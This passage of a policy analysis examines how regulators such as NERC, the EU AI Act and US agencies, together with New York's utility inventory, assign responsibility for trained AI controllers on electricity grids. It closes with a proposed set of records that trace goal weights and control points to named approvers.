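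Approval can also lag behind retraining. If a company retrains its controller every month, it will have produced four newer versions by the end of a four-month review and sixty by the five-year evaluation. Even after four months, the approval will cover an old version that nobody wants to use.

The simplest rule would prohibit retraining between reviews. A controller whose parameters stay fixed is closer to the kind of scheme that PRC-012-2 was written for, and the reviewer can test the exact version that will run. But the controller may get worse as the grid changes. This risk is probably acceptable for a controller that acts within seconds and can disconnect a city, because the company can always fall back on a conventional scheme while it waits for the next review. The prohibition is harder to justify for an assistant that only gives advice.

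Other parts of the standard would carry over well. Owners can answer the questions required after each operation without understanding the controller's logic, because the questions are about what happened on the grid. But the 120-day deadline for analysis would need to be shorter, because a company that retrained monthly could have replaced the controller three times before it finished analysing a mistake.

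### Which changes should trigger a new review

Under PRC-012-2, an owner needs a new review after changing the conditions a scheme monitors, the actions it takes, its logic or its redundancy, or after replacing hardware with something that works differently. An owner doesn't need one after correcting an error in the logic or changing only the level at which the scheme acts. NERC's example of the latter is raising the trigger from 1,000 to 1,100 amps in a scheme that disconnects customers to reduce the load on a line.

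The exemption for trigger levels saves a lot of paperwork, but it covers more than routine adjustments. When the line carries 1,050 amps, the old setting disconnects customers, and the new one keeps them supplied but lets the line run hotter. The owner can make this tradeoff between an outage and risk to the line without anyone's approval.

Retraining fits these categories badly. It changes every part of the controller's logic, so a strict reviewer could demand a full review each time. But an owner could argue that retraining only adjusts numbers, as a change to a trigger level does, or that it corrects errors. The EU AI Act's concept of a "substantial modification" raises a related problem.

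A better test would consider the controller's permitted actions, objectives and behaviour. The controller should need a full review if its owner gives it new actions, new data inputs or a new part of the grid to act on, much as PRC-012-2 already requires. It should also need one if its goal weights or hard limits change, however small the change to the code. For trained controllers, this rule should be stricter than the exemption for trigger levels, because a new goal weight can alter the controller's behaviour everywhere.

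A controller retrained on newer data with the same objective could go through a faster check. The reviewer would run the old and new versions through the same simulated situations, some of them unknown to the owner, and compare the actions they choose. Suppose the versions choose different actions in 300 of 10,000 situations. In 290 of these, the new action is at least as good as the old one, but in the other ten it overloads a line in a neighbouring company's grid. A rule that allowed differences in up to 5 per cent of situations would pass the new version, so the reviewer has to consider how serious the differences are as well as how many there are.

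Alternatively, the reviewer could approve a fixed program that blocks unsafe actions, like the shield described at the start, and let the owner retrain the controller behind it as often as it likes. This would save a lot of work. But a shield that checks one controller's actions may miss the combined effect of several. The Spanish wind and solar plants that kept to their fixed power factor show that equipment can follow its own rule while the grid becomes less stable.

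Some reviews should therefore take place even when the controller hasn't changed. A large new solar park, a neighbour's new AI controller or a changed voltage limit could make an approved design unsafe. NERC already allows an evaluation before the five years are up if material changes to the grid could affect a scheme. For trained controllers, early evaluation should be compulsory after such changes. The reliability coordinator would have to start it, because the owner may not know what its neighbours have installed.

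The coordinator should also decide whether a change needs a full review or only the faster check, because an owner who wants quick approval would have an incentive to describe a new goal weight as routine retraining. To catch this, the coordinator would need each version's training objective and test results, and a record of which version was running when.

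## The EU AI Act: duties of providers and deployers

In North America, a reliability coordinator has to approve a remedial action scheme before its owner may use it. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, relies more on the provider, who has most of the duties for a high-risk AI system, including checking that it complies. From 2 December 2027, these duties will apply to some of the AI that helps run electricity grids.

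The Act divides duties by legal role rather than profession. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. An AI practitioner and a power engineer who work for the same vendor therefore both act for the provider. If a system operator's own staff build a controller for its control room, the system operator is both provider and deployer.

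The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes a new definition of "safety component", the term that determines whether most of the duties apply to a grid controller.

### When a grid controller is high-risk

An AI system used in electricity supply is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2). A safety component fulfils a safety function, or endangers people's health and safety or property if it fails. Since July 2026, the definition has specified that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks.

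The amendment also excludes AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a vendor sells a controller that switches lines to reduce redispatch costs. A bad action could overload a line and black out a hospital. The vendor could claim the exclusion by calling the controller an optimisation tool, and a regulator could reply that its failure would endanger patients.

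The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "safety component" more narrowly than the Act's recitals might suggest. Recital 55 concerns failures that could endanger lives on a large scale or seriously disrupt social and economic activity, and gives water pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as examples. Under the guidelines, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous situation, adjusting equipment to limit damage, or supervising another safety system. Tools that only inform, support or optimise do not qualify.

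This fits a controller that stops a line from overheating, but it is a weaker fit for one that prevents a blackout, because customers can lose power for hours without any damage to the grid.

The Commission would also limit the category to companies that a member state has identified as critical under a separate EU directive. As the law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the same controller would therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. The microgrids that Gazos and colleagues studied would probably fall outside the category, since few would be important enough for a government to designate their operators as critical.

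The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* in May 2026, before the new definition, so the final version may differ. It should appear by the end of 2026, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*. As the draft explains, even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

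### Controllers that may fall outside

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists examples from the electricity sector, and some are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability. It is not high-risk if it finds anomalies for a human operator to check, to help the operator make better decisions. Many control-room tools would fit both descriptions.

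Another example is AI that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand. The Commission accepts that an error could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it sees no direct link to harm and so doesn't class the system as high-risk. The amended Act covers systems whose failure would endanger health and safety and doesn't explicitly require a direct link, so this example may need to be reconsidered.

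It is also unclear how the human operator's role affects whether a system is high-risk. Under the guidelines, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve each action. Yet the Commission excludes a tool that warns of outages partly because it doesn't act by itself and only gives the control room more options. An assistant like TenneT's, which leaves the choice of plan to the operator, could be excluded for the same reason.

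Applied to the kinds of controller discussed so far, the draft guidelines would probably give these results for a company designated as critical:

| Controller | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relay with a fixed current limit | Outside the Act | Probably not an AI system, since it infers nothing |
| Demand forecaster | Not high-risk | No direct safety function |
| Assistant that recommends switching | Unclear | Supports safety decisions but doesn't act |
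| Trained controller that switches lines to prevent damage | High-risk | Adjusts equipment to limit damage |
| The same controller behind a conventional shield | Unclear | A backup may prevent the damage |

The last row matters most for accountability. The Commission wants the assessment to take account of any backup that directly protects the infrastructure. A vendor could argue that the shield protects the grid and the trained controller merely optimises within the limits it sets. The shield follows fixed rules, so it may not be an AI system. If both points held, neither part would be high-risk, although the trained controller would still choose between cost and risk whenever the shield allowed more than one action. The guidelines treat AI systems that work together as one system, so that a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a product into modules. But this rule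 may not apply if one of the two parts isn't AI.

Providers can also claim an exemption for AI that falls under Annex III but poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a preparatory task. A provider that uses this exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system and register it. McCann FitzGerald expect the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since directly protecting a grid is more than a preparatory task.

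A provider that decides its controller isn't a safety component doesn't need the exemption, so the duty to write down its reasons doesn't seem to apply. A system operator would be wise to ask for the reasons anyway.

### What the provider has to document

If a controller is high-risk, its provider has to run a risk management process for as long as the controller is in use. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, reduces them through the design where it can, and tests the controller against measures and thresholds set beforehand. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 doesn't specify who makes that judgement. The provider's staff could accept a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a blackout on behalf of a town they have no connection to.

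The provider must also make sure that the training data suit the place where the controller will run, and check the data for gaps. For a grid, this takes local knowledge, such as which lines are often out for repair in spring. A provider without a power engineer would struggle to do this well, but the Act doesn't require the provider to employ one or to consult the customer's engineers.

Goal weights belong in the technical documentation because Annex IV of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to describe what the system is designed to optimise and how much the different parameters matter. The provider must keep this documentation available to the authorities for ten years and must also have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. An official with both documents could often work out who approved a weight.

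The Act doesn't settle who should choose how much weight a controller gives to outages relative to redispatch. Suppose a junior practitioner at a vendor decides that an outage should count five times as much as redispatch. If the vendor records the weight, assesses the risks and passes its own tests, it may well comply with the Act. The same would be true if the customer's engineers or the regulator had chosen the weight.

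The system operator buying the controller may also learn less about it than the authorities do. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must cover the controller's purpose, accuracy and limitations, the situations that could make it dangerous, and the measures for human oversight. The article doesn't list goal weights, though they might count as a characteristic the buyer needs to know. A cautious operator would write them into the purchase contract.

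A provider also needs a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool or component for the controller, such as a pretrained forecasting model. The agreement has to specify the information, technical access and help the supplier will give so that the provider can meet its duties. This would help a team whose model was mostly trained by a company with no experience of grids.

Most free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not. A vendor that built a controller from AINETUS, the open-source assistant that RTE and TenneT helped to develop, would have to find out the assistant's limitations without such an agreement. Reading the code would help, though less for understanding a neural network inside it.

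### Human oversight and logs

The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The provider can build oversight measures into the controller or describe measures for the deployer to carry out.

A grid has no obvious safe state to stop in. Stopping a controller partway through a sequence of three switching operations might leave a line more heavily loaded than it was before the sequence began. A power engineer would have to work out what the controller should do when someone presses the stop button, and an AI practitioner would have to program it.

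The overseers must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. TenneT's user test of GridOptions left this risk unresolved. Awareness may not help much when an overseer on a night shift has ten minutes to decide.

The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The Act doesn't define competence, but in a control room it would usually mean an experienced operator, so the law comes close to requiring a domain expert. Authority matters because even a highly competent operator may be unable to act in time if they have to wake a manager before overriding the controller.

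These duties start after someone has chosen the goals and control points. An operator can reject an action that would put too much strain on a line, but rejecting it doesn't change the controller's weights, so the controller will keep proposing similar actions until someone changes it.

Both provider and deployer must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a grid. Spain's regulator opened its first proceedings over the 2025 blackout almost a year later, by which time a company that kept its logs for six months could have deleted them. The logs record what the system did, but they may not record why an operator accepted it.

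If using the controller as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also report serious incidents, including a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A blackout that ends within a day might not count as irreversible, but the deployer would still have to report it if it caused a death or serious damage to property.

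### A system operator that changes the weights

Suppose a system operator buys a high-risk controller from a vendor and becomes its deployer. The controller relieves overloaded lines by switching and redispatch, with a weight of 0.6 on avoiding overloads and 0.4 on cost. The operator later changes these weights and retrains the controller. If the change is a "substantial modification", the operator becomes the provider of the changed controller, with all of a provider's duties.

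A change is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Second, the change affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Let the vendor's assessment allow retraining with any weight on overloads between 0.5 and 0.7, provided that no more than 2 in 1,000 simulated situations end with an overloaded line. The outcome then depends on what the system operator changes:

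| Change by the system operator | Planned by the vendor? | Overloads per 1,000 | Likely role afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the weight to 0.55 | Yes | 2 | Deployer |
| Lowers the weight to 0.3 | No | 9 | Provider |
| Raises the weight to 0.8 | No | 1 | Unclear |
| Keeps 0.6 but lets the controller disconnect customers | No | 2 | Provider |

At 0.3, the controller no longer meets the safety standard the vendor tested, so the change affects compliance. Letting the controller disconnect customers changes its purpose, regardless of its test results.

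The weight of 0.8 is harder to classify. The vendor didn't plan for it, but the controller now causes fewer overloads. The system operator could argue that compliance is unaffected and it is still a deployer. A strict regulator could answer that the risk assessment and the instructions now describe a different controller. On that reading, almost any unplanned retraining would count, which would discourage system operators from making their controllers safer. This case shows why the electricity industry association Eurelectric (2025) asked the Commission to clarify the term in its response to a consultation.

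The range from 0.5 to 0.7 gives the vendor a good deal of power over the system operator's choices. The operator remains a deployer if it chooses a weight within that range, but may have to take on a provider's paperwork if it goes outside. A wider range would leave more of the decision to the people who know the grid, but the vendor would have to test it, perhaps with a separate training run for each weight.

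A system operator that becomes the provider has to assess the controller again, write the technical documentation and set up a quality management system. It will need AI practitioners as well as power engineers. The vendor is no longer the provider of that version, but it still has to help. According to Osborne Clarke's text, this includes handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the controller can fail, and giving access for testing. The duty doesn't override trade secrets, so the two companies may disagree about whether the vendor has to disclose the reward function.

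The vendor also has no duty to help if the AI system it sold wasn't high-risk and it clearly specified that the system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A system operator that bought a tool on these terms to reduce redispatch costs, then used it to protect lines from damage, would become a provider with no right to the vendor's documentation.

The result may be different if the system operator asks the vendor to retrain the controller with a weight of 0.3. The vendor then supplies the new version under its own name, so it probably remains the provider, even though the operator's engineers chose the weight. The vendor would be sensible to record who requested the change, and to refuse it if the test results were as bad as those in the table.

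### Controllers already in use

The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, but did not make the new date depend on the standards.

A high-risk controller already in service on 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, according to McCann FitzGerald.

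This protects companies that bought a controller in good faith under the old rules. It also gives a system operator a reason to buy before the deadline and leave the design unchanged. Retraining on newer data might not count as a significant change in design, but adding a new goal might, so the operator could put off adding one even when the grid needs it.

### Lighter rules for critical infrastructure

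Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, providers in most high-risk areas, including critical infrastructure, assess their own systems, so no outside body checks the controller before it enters service. The vendor has an interest in passing its own test and may know nothing about the neighbouring grid. NERC's standard for remedial action schemes is meant to prevent both problems. Authorities can request the documentation later, but they need a reason to do so.

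The 2024 text also has three exceptions for critical infrastructure. One concerns the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to assess how a high-risk system could harm people's rights before they use it, but exempts systems used in critical infrastructure. Eurelectric had asked whether a company that builds a high-risk system for itself must carry out this assessment, and for a grid controller the answer appears to be no.

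The provider's risk management has to cover fundamental rights even where the exemption applies, though the provider is unlikely to know which streets have many elderly residents or poorly insulated homes. The system operator or the local utility could find out, but the exemption means that neither has to.

Under Article 49, providers register infrastructure systems at national level instead of in the EU's database, much of which is open to the public. This is easy to defend, since a public list of which controllers protect which grids would help an attacker. But it also keeps outsiders from scrutinising these systems the way traders and the market monitor scrutinised PJM's penalties.

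Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a company relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them. Infrastructure is again exempt, which makes sense for most actions on a grid. Splitting a substation, for example, slightly changes the flow on dozens of lines, and nobody could sensibly demand a personal explanation of it.

The exemption is harder to justify when a controller selects which customers to disconnect. If one estate loses power for 17 hours while the next one keeps it, the residents have a good reason to ask why. A general explanation of how the controller ranks circuits might satisfy them without revealing where the grid is weak.

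Other laws partly fill the gap. System operators already have to justify unusual remedies to their regulator, and EU emergency rules give a public body a say in the list of high-priority users. However, a country may appoint a different authority to enforce the AI Act. One authority would then have the controller's weights while another judged how the system operator used them. Unless they shared their files, both might miss that a weight had caused the decision.

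### Industry, critics and liability

Eurelectric wanted the high-risk category to cover only AI that directly affects safety components in the electricity supply. It warned that companies without the staff to meet the documentation and logging requirements could have to shut down useful algorithms. This is believable for a small utility with two data scientists, but less so for a company that already keeps detailed records of every relay.

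Eurelectric's *Wired for tomorrow* (2026) asked for energy-sector guidelines on what counts as a safety component, and for policies that promote AI outside the high-risk category. *Roadmap for digitalisation and AI in energy* (2025), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, similarly called for clear, proportionate classification and timely standards. The contradictory examples of anomaly detection suggest that both associations are right to ask for clarity. Whether the high-risk category should also be narrow is a separate question, and a narrow category would save their members money.

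According to the Florence School of Regulation, critics often find the definition too narrow already and worry that it leaves out AI that manages demand. For example, a company whose software controls 200,000 heat pumps, each using 2 kilowatts, could remove 400 megawatts of demand by turning them all off at once. That is more than the 355 megawatts of generation that disconnected in Granada at the start of Spain's cascade. The draft guidelines might still treat the software as optimisation, and the company might not be a designated critical entity.

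The transmission operators' association, ENTSO-E (2025), was less concerned with narrowing the category. It asked for safety standards designed for critical infrastructure, clear liability rules for AI used in control rooms, simulator training for the staff who will work with it, and ways to ensure that AI supports human operators without replacing their oversight.

The Act contains no rules on who pays for damage. The Florence School of Regulation explains that the EU withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI and extended its product liability law to software instead. That law doesn't cover damage to an electricity network caused by a faulty AI system, so the victim has to rely on national rules, which vary by country. If the controller retrained at 0.3 overloaded a line and wrecked a neighbouring company's transformer, the AI Act would identify who should have assessed the risk,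 but national law would decide who pays for the transformer.

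## US guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, and New York's audit of utilities

US power companies mostly get advice on AI, whereas the AI Act will impose legal duties on the companies that build and use high-risk grid controllers. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, surveyed the electricity sector in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025) and found no widespread regulation of AI. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the cybersecurity agency CISA and NERC, which also writes the grid's binding reliability standards, have each published voluntary guidance. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator began asking companies what AI they use.

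### The DHS framework: roles along the supply chain

DHS and its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board published their Roles and Responsibilities Framework on 14 November 2024. The roles include cloud and computing providers, AI developers, and infrastructure owners and operators, according to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). In the framework, an "operator" is a company such as a utility, not the person on shift in the control room. InformationWeek's *DHS Releases Secure AI Framework for Critical Infrastructure* (2024) adds that DHS considers each role across five areas, including secure environments and responsible design of models and systems.

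Goal weights, if this scheme covers them at all, fall under responsible design, but that doesn't settle who chooses them. In the earlier example, a vendor's controller counts an outage five times as much as redispatch. That weight is part of the model's design, which suggests the developer should choose it, but it also reflects a judgment about how reliable one particular grid should be, which suggests the owner should. If each company assumes the other has considered the weight, it may go unexamined.

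One company can also be both an infrastructure owner and an AI developer. Stewart and colleagues describe Dairyland Power Cooperative, which owns infrastructure on its own grid and built a generative AI platform called VoltWrite that it now offers to other rural cooperatives.

The DHS framework is voluntary (Morrison Foerster, 2025). According to Alston & Bird, DHS meant it to complement earlier federal policy, including Executive Order 14110 on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Companies can still follow the framework, but they now have less reason to expect federal officials to check whether they do.

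### The CISA principles: duties for the owner

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries published more detailed advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on using AI in the computers and devices that control physical equipment. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, but companies may also apply it to older kinds of automation.

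The agencies advise companies that own or operate critical infrastructure to understand the risks of AI, train their staff, decide whether there is a business case for it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The companies should also understand what part their vendors play. The agencies worry that false alarms distract operators on shift, and that operators who rely too much on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Former operators in the microgrid study would face the second problem in an extreme form.

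The agencies use the Purdue Model, which sorts industrial equipment into levels. Sensors and switches are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks above them. The agencies' examples of AI include small pre-trained models at level 1 that help balance load or maintain a safe state, and software at levels 2 and 3 that detects faults early, predicts maintenance needs or gives operators recommendations. TenneT's GridOptions would fit at level 3.

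This is useful for seeing where companies typically put AI, but it leaves open who should approve moving it. If a utility let a level 3 assistant send its recommendations straight to the switches, a mistake could have far more serious consequences, even if the model stayed the same.

None of the four principles, as the agencies summarise them, covers how to weigh one goal against another, though the business case comes closest. The agencies warn about model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. A badly chosen weight is a different fault, because a controller whose predictions stay accurate can still give too little weight to preventing outages.

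### The NERC white paper: questions for buyers and users

NERC published its white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024 for decision-makers, regulators and the people who use the tools. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC's surveys and interviews showed that companies were already using AI for this work. NERC therefore suggested questions for working out what a tool can do and what a company must change to use it properly, rather than arguing about whether companies should use AI.

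NERC's white paper gives control-room operators a larger role than the other two documents seem to. NERC argues that new technologies have often failed at first because people gave too little thought to how humans would work with them. It rejects designs that treat "humans as hazards" and wants operators to be able to question the accuracy of a system's answers. It also expects AI to free some of operators' attention, provided employers don't fill the time with other tasks.

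Questioning accuracy won't reveal a badly chosen weight, though. Suppose an assistant recommends running a line at 97 per cent of its limit rather than paying for redispatch, and the operator confirms that the 97 per cent figure is correct. The recommendation may still be poor because the designers gave too little weight to the risk of a second failure, and the operator can't see this from the flow on the line.

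The white paper is advice and is not one of NERC's enforceable standards. But NERC is better placed than DHS or CISA to turn its advice into a rule for the grid, because it already has a procedure for writing such rules.

### Idaho's ranking by consequence

A utility may use AI both to sort customers' emails and to operate protection equipment, and examining the two uses with equal care would be wasteful. Stewart and colleagues propose starting with the consequences of failure. They break an application into parts, analyse what a failure or an attack could do, and place engineering controls where the harm would be greatest. Autonomous protection may need a fallback and a way to take manual control, while energy reports for customers can tolerate more automation.

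The ranking has to apply to each use of a model, as a hypothetical case shows. A utility buys one demand forecaster and uses it at a substation whose transformer can carry 40 megawatts. On a hot evening, the model forecasts a peak of 37 megawatts, but demand reaches 43 megawatts.

| Use of the forecast | What the error of 6 megawatts does | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly report to customers | The report contains a wrong figure | Correct it next month |
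| Advice to a control-room operator | The operator sees demand rising faster than forecast and moves customers to another substation | Show actual demand beside the forecast |
| Automatic control of a battery | The controller sells the stored energy in the afternoon, the transformer overloads, and 9,000 homes lose power | Keep a reserve in the battery whatever the forecast |

A battery reserve that could supply 5 megawatts for two hours would have covered the excess of 3 megawatts, if the peak lasted no longer than that. But the utility couldn't have sold those 10 megawatt-hours. Someone therefore has to choose the size of the reserve, which is another trade-off between cost and outages.

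The ranking also needs a measure of harm. Counted in home-hours without power, an outage that affects 10,000 homes for an hour (10,000 home-hours) is worse than one that affects 300 homes for a day (7,200). In a Texas freeze, though, most people would consider the day-long outage worse. A utility should record who chose the measure, because it determines which AI systems are examined thoroughly.

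Stewart and colleagues describe the risk as shared among utilities, vendors, regulators, developers and those who maintain the systems. Like Gazos and colleagues, they also want AI experts and grid experts to coordinate closely. Their description of shared risk accurately reflects how things can go wrong, but it is a weak basis for allocating responsibility because each party can blame the other four.

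### New York asks for inventories

On 17 September 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission voted to require the state's utilities to report on their use of AI every six months. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, called this an audit of gas, water and electric utilities, but so far it is closer to a questionnaire. The utilities describe their own systems, and the commission will use their answers to work out what regulation is needed, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

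The order therefore started with no findings or recommendations. Utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to file their first reports. The commission wants to know how they use AI and which types they use, such as machine learning or generative AI. Its chairman, Rory Christian, acknowledged that some utilities already use AI and that customers may benefit. Dennis DiBari of the Department of Public Service called a failure or misconfiguration of these systems "a new risk category". National Grid, one of the utilities, promised to provide the inventory and said it has controls to protect customer data and comply with the law.

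New York's state comptroller has conducted conventional audits of AI, but of public agencies. Government Technology reports that one audit, covering January 2019 to November 2024, examined four state agencies, including the transport and motor vehicle departments, and found central guidance and oversight "inadequate". Such an audit publicly reports how an organisation's practice differs from what it ought to do, which an inventory alone can't show.

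Self-reported inventories also need checking. In a letter quoted in WXXI News' *Utility rate probe status unclear after N.Y. comptroller responds to lawmaker* (2026), the comptroller said a 2020 audit had faulted the same commission for not verifying utilities' data, some of which was inaccurate. The commission may have improved since then, but a utility can easily leave out an AI system by accident, for example when a vendor adds a trained model in a routine product update.

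Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that no state commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations as of August 2026. Arizona had opened an inquiry and asked utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned their state's regulator to review utilities' use of AI. They want details of each AI system, the level of human oversight, the protocols that govern it and the vendors involved, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

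Connecticut's questions would come closer to identifying the people responsible, but a utility could still answer them with "switching assistant, machine learning, supplied by vendor A, operator approves every action." That entry might be accurate and still not tell a reader that an outage counts five times as much as redispatch, or who decided that it should.

### Guidance or binding rules

One argument for guidance is that it can be issued faster than standards. Stewart and colleagues expect AI adoption to outpace standards and regulation, so they call for other approaches. Grid standards are slow to take effect. The standard for remedial action schemes did so more than three years after FERC approved it, and a vendor could replace its model many times in that period. CISA and its partners could cover AI agents in their guidance without waiting for anyone's approval.

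Guidance also suits varied systems, since a rule written for a controller that operates switches would make little sense for software that looks for cracked insulators in photographs. Because few companies have much experience with trained controllers, a detailed rule written now might require practices that turn out to be useless.

These are good reasons not to prescribe how to train or test a controller. They are less persuasive as reasons not to require disclosure, because rapid changes in technology don't make it safer for a company to keep no record of its goal weights.

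Voluntary advice also depends on follow-up. In 2023 the state comptroller found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance in New York City's agencies. When an auditor checked again three years later, the city had only partially implemented the recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A utility that ignores the CISA principles may never face a similar check.

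Another reason for a binding rule, and one the industry could welcome, is that it would give small utilities bargaining power that advice can't. Stewart and colleagues point out that smaller utilities often can't persuade a provider to adjust its product. If a cooperative with 20,000 customers asks a vendor for the weights in its reward function, the vendor can refuse and lose only one small sale. If every utility had to hold those weights, the vendor would have to supply them or leave the market.

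Mondaq's analysis, which is written for power generators, notes that NERC's standards are mandatory for American companies whether or not they use AI. It leaves open whether a company would face the same enforcement for an AI-driven decision that breaks a standard as for a human one. When NERC sets a penalty, it considers whether the company had a compliance programme and reported the violation itself, so following the guidance might help a company that has broken a standard.

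A controller can keep every line within its limits, meet every standard, and still trade outages against cost in a way customers would reject. Penalties for violations won't reveal that choice.

Regulators should make record-keeping compulsory and leave methods to guidance. A requirement to record a weight and who approved it can apply to any kind of model, and FERC already requires market operators to publish their penalty weights. Applying the requirement to every email filter would create a lot of paperwork, so full records could be limited to high-consequence uses.

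A utility would then have a reason to rank its systems too low, and the regulator would have to check. Suppose a utility lists 40 AI systems and ranks five of them as high-consequence. The regulator examines those five and draws another five at random from the remaining 35. If the utility has ranked seven of the 35 too low, the chance that the sample misses all seven is

(28 × 27 × 26 × 25 × 24) / (35 × 34 × 33 × 32 × 31) ≈ 0.30

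The regulator has about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one wrongly ranked system after one half-yearly report, and about a 91 per cent chance after two, if it draws a fresh sample each time. This assumes that the list is complete and that examiners can recognise a wrong rank, which takes some knowledge of both grids and AI.

### Records that lead to a named person

CISA and its partners warn that an audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce, partly because people can't always tell how a model reached its output. The decisions people make about a controller are much easier to record. An auditor can find out who approved the formula used to train a neural network without understanding the network itself.

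Five records would be enough to trace most goal weights and control points. The examples in the table are invented.

| Record | What it should contain | Example for a goal weight | Example for a control point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The choice, the reason and the person who proposed it | An outage counts 5 and redispatch counts 1, proposed by the head of operations | The controller may operate switches in three substations |
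| Alternatives | The other options and what the team expected from each | Weights of 3 and 8 | Recommendations only, or all nine substations |
| Test results | The exact version, the simulated situations and the failures | 4 overloads in 10,000 situations | No failed switching sequences in 500 trials |
| Approval | Name, post, date and any objections | The chief engineer, over an objection about cost | The chief engineer, after the neighbouring grid company agreed |
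| Later changes | Every change, with the same details as the original decision | Weight lowered to 3 in version 12 | A fourth substation added in May |

The decision record should include weights that go by other names, such as thresholds and the rules that shorten a list of plans. It should also include defaults. If a vendor ships a controller with a weight of 5 and the utility doesn't change it, someone at the utility has accepted that value, and the record should name that person.

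The alternatives are the record a busy team is most likely to skip. Without them, an auditor can see that the chief engineer approved 5 but can't tell whether anyone considered 8 or knew its drawbacks. A team could invent two bad alternatives to make its favourite look good. Recording tests of each alternative makes this harder, because the team would have to train and run them.

For example, suppose a second failure on a January evening blacks out a town when the controller has not ordered redispatch. The auditor first checks the controller's log and finds that version 14 was running. The chief engineer's approval covers version 11, which had a weight of 5. The list of changes shows that an AI practitioner lowered the weight to 3 in version 12, after a complaint about costs, and that nobody approved the change. Versions 13 and 14 kept the lower weight.

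The auditor can now ask the practitioner whether someone else requested the change, and ask the chief engineer why the utility could put a new version into service without a signature. It would be unfair to blame only the practitioner, who may have done what a manager wanted. The auditor would also have to test version 11 on the same evening's data, because the controller might have made the same choice with a weight of 5.

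This works only if the log identifies the version reliably. The utility can calculate a cryptographic hash of each controller file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. If the hash of the running controller matches the one in the test report, the utility tested the version it is using. An auditor should also start from an approval and check that the approved version is the one in service.

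For a control point, the important change may be a single setting. A vendor's update might add a feature that lets an assistant send commands directly to the switches, but leave it turned off. Months later, someone on a short-staffed shift turns it on. The model hasn't changed, so its hash stays the same. The utility therefore has to log permissions separately, and only people with the authority to approve a control point should be able to change them.

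If approval rests with a named person, a company could have a junior engineer sign everything and then blame that engineer after a blackout. The approver should therefore have enough authority to refuse or delay a project and enough time to read the test results. Recording objections protects lower-ranking staff and gives the approver a reason to take the objections seriously.

The record should give the approver's post as well as their name, so that someone is still accountable after the approver retires. Stewart and colleagues raise the related problem of vendors that don't stay in business for long. A utility that relies on its vendor to store the training objective and the test results could lose both if the vendor goes bankrupt, so it should keep its own copies from the day the controller enters service until well after the controller has been replaced.
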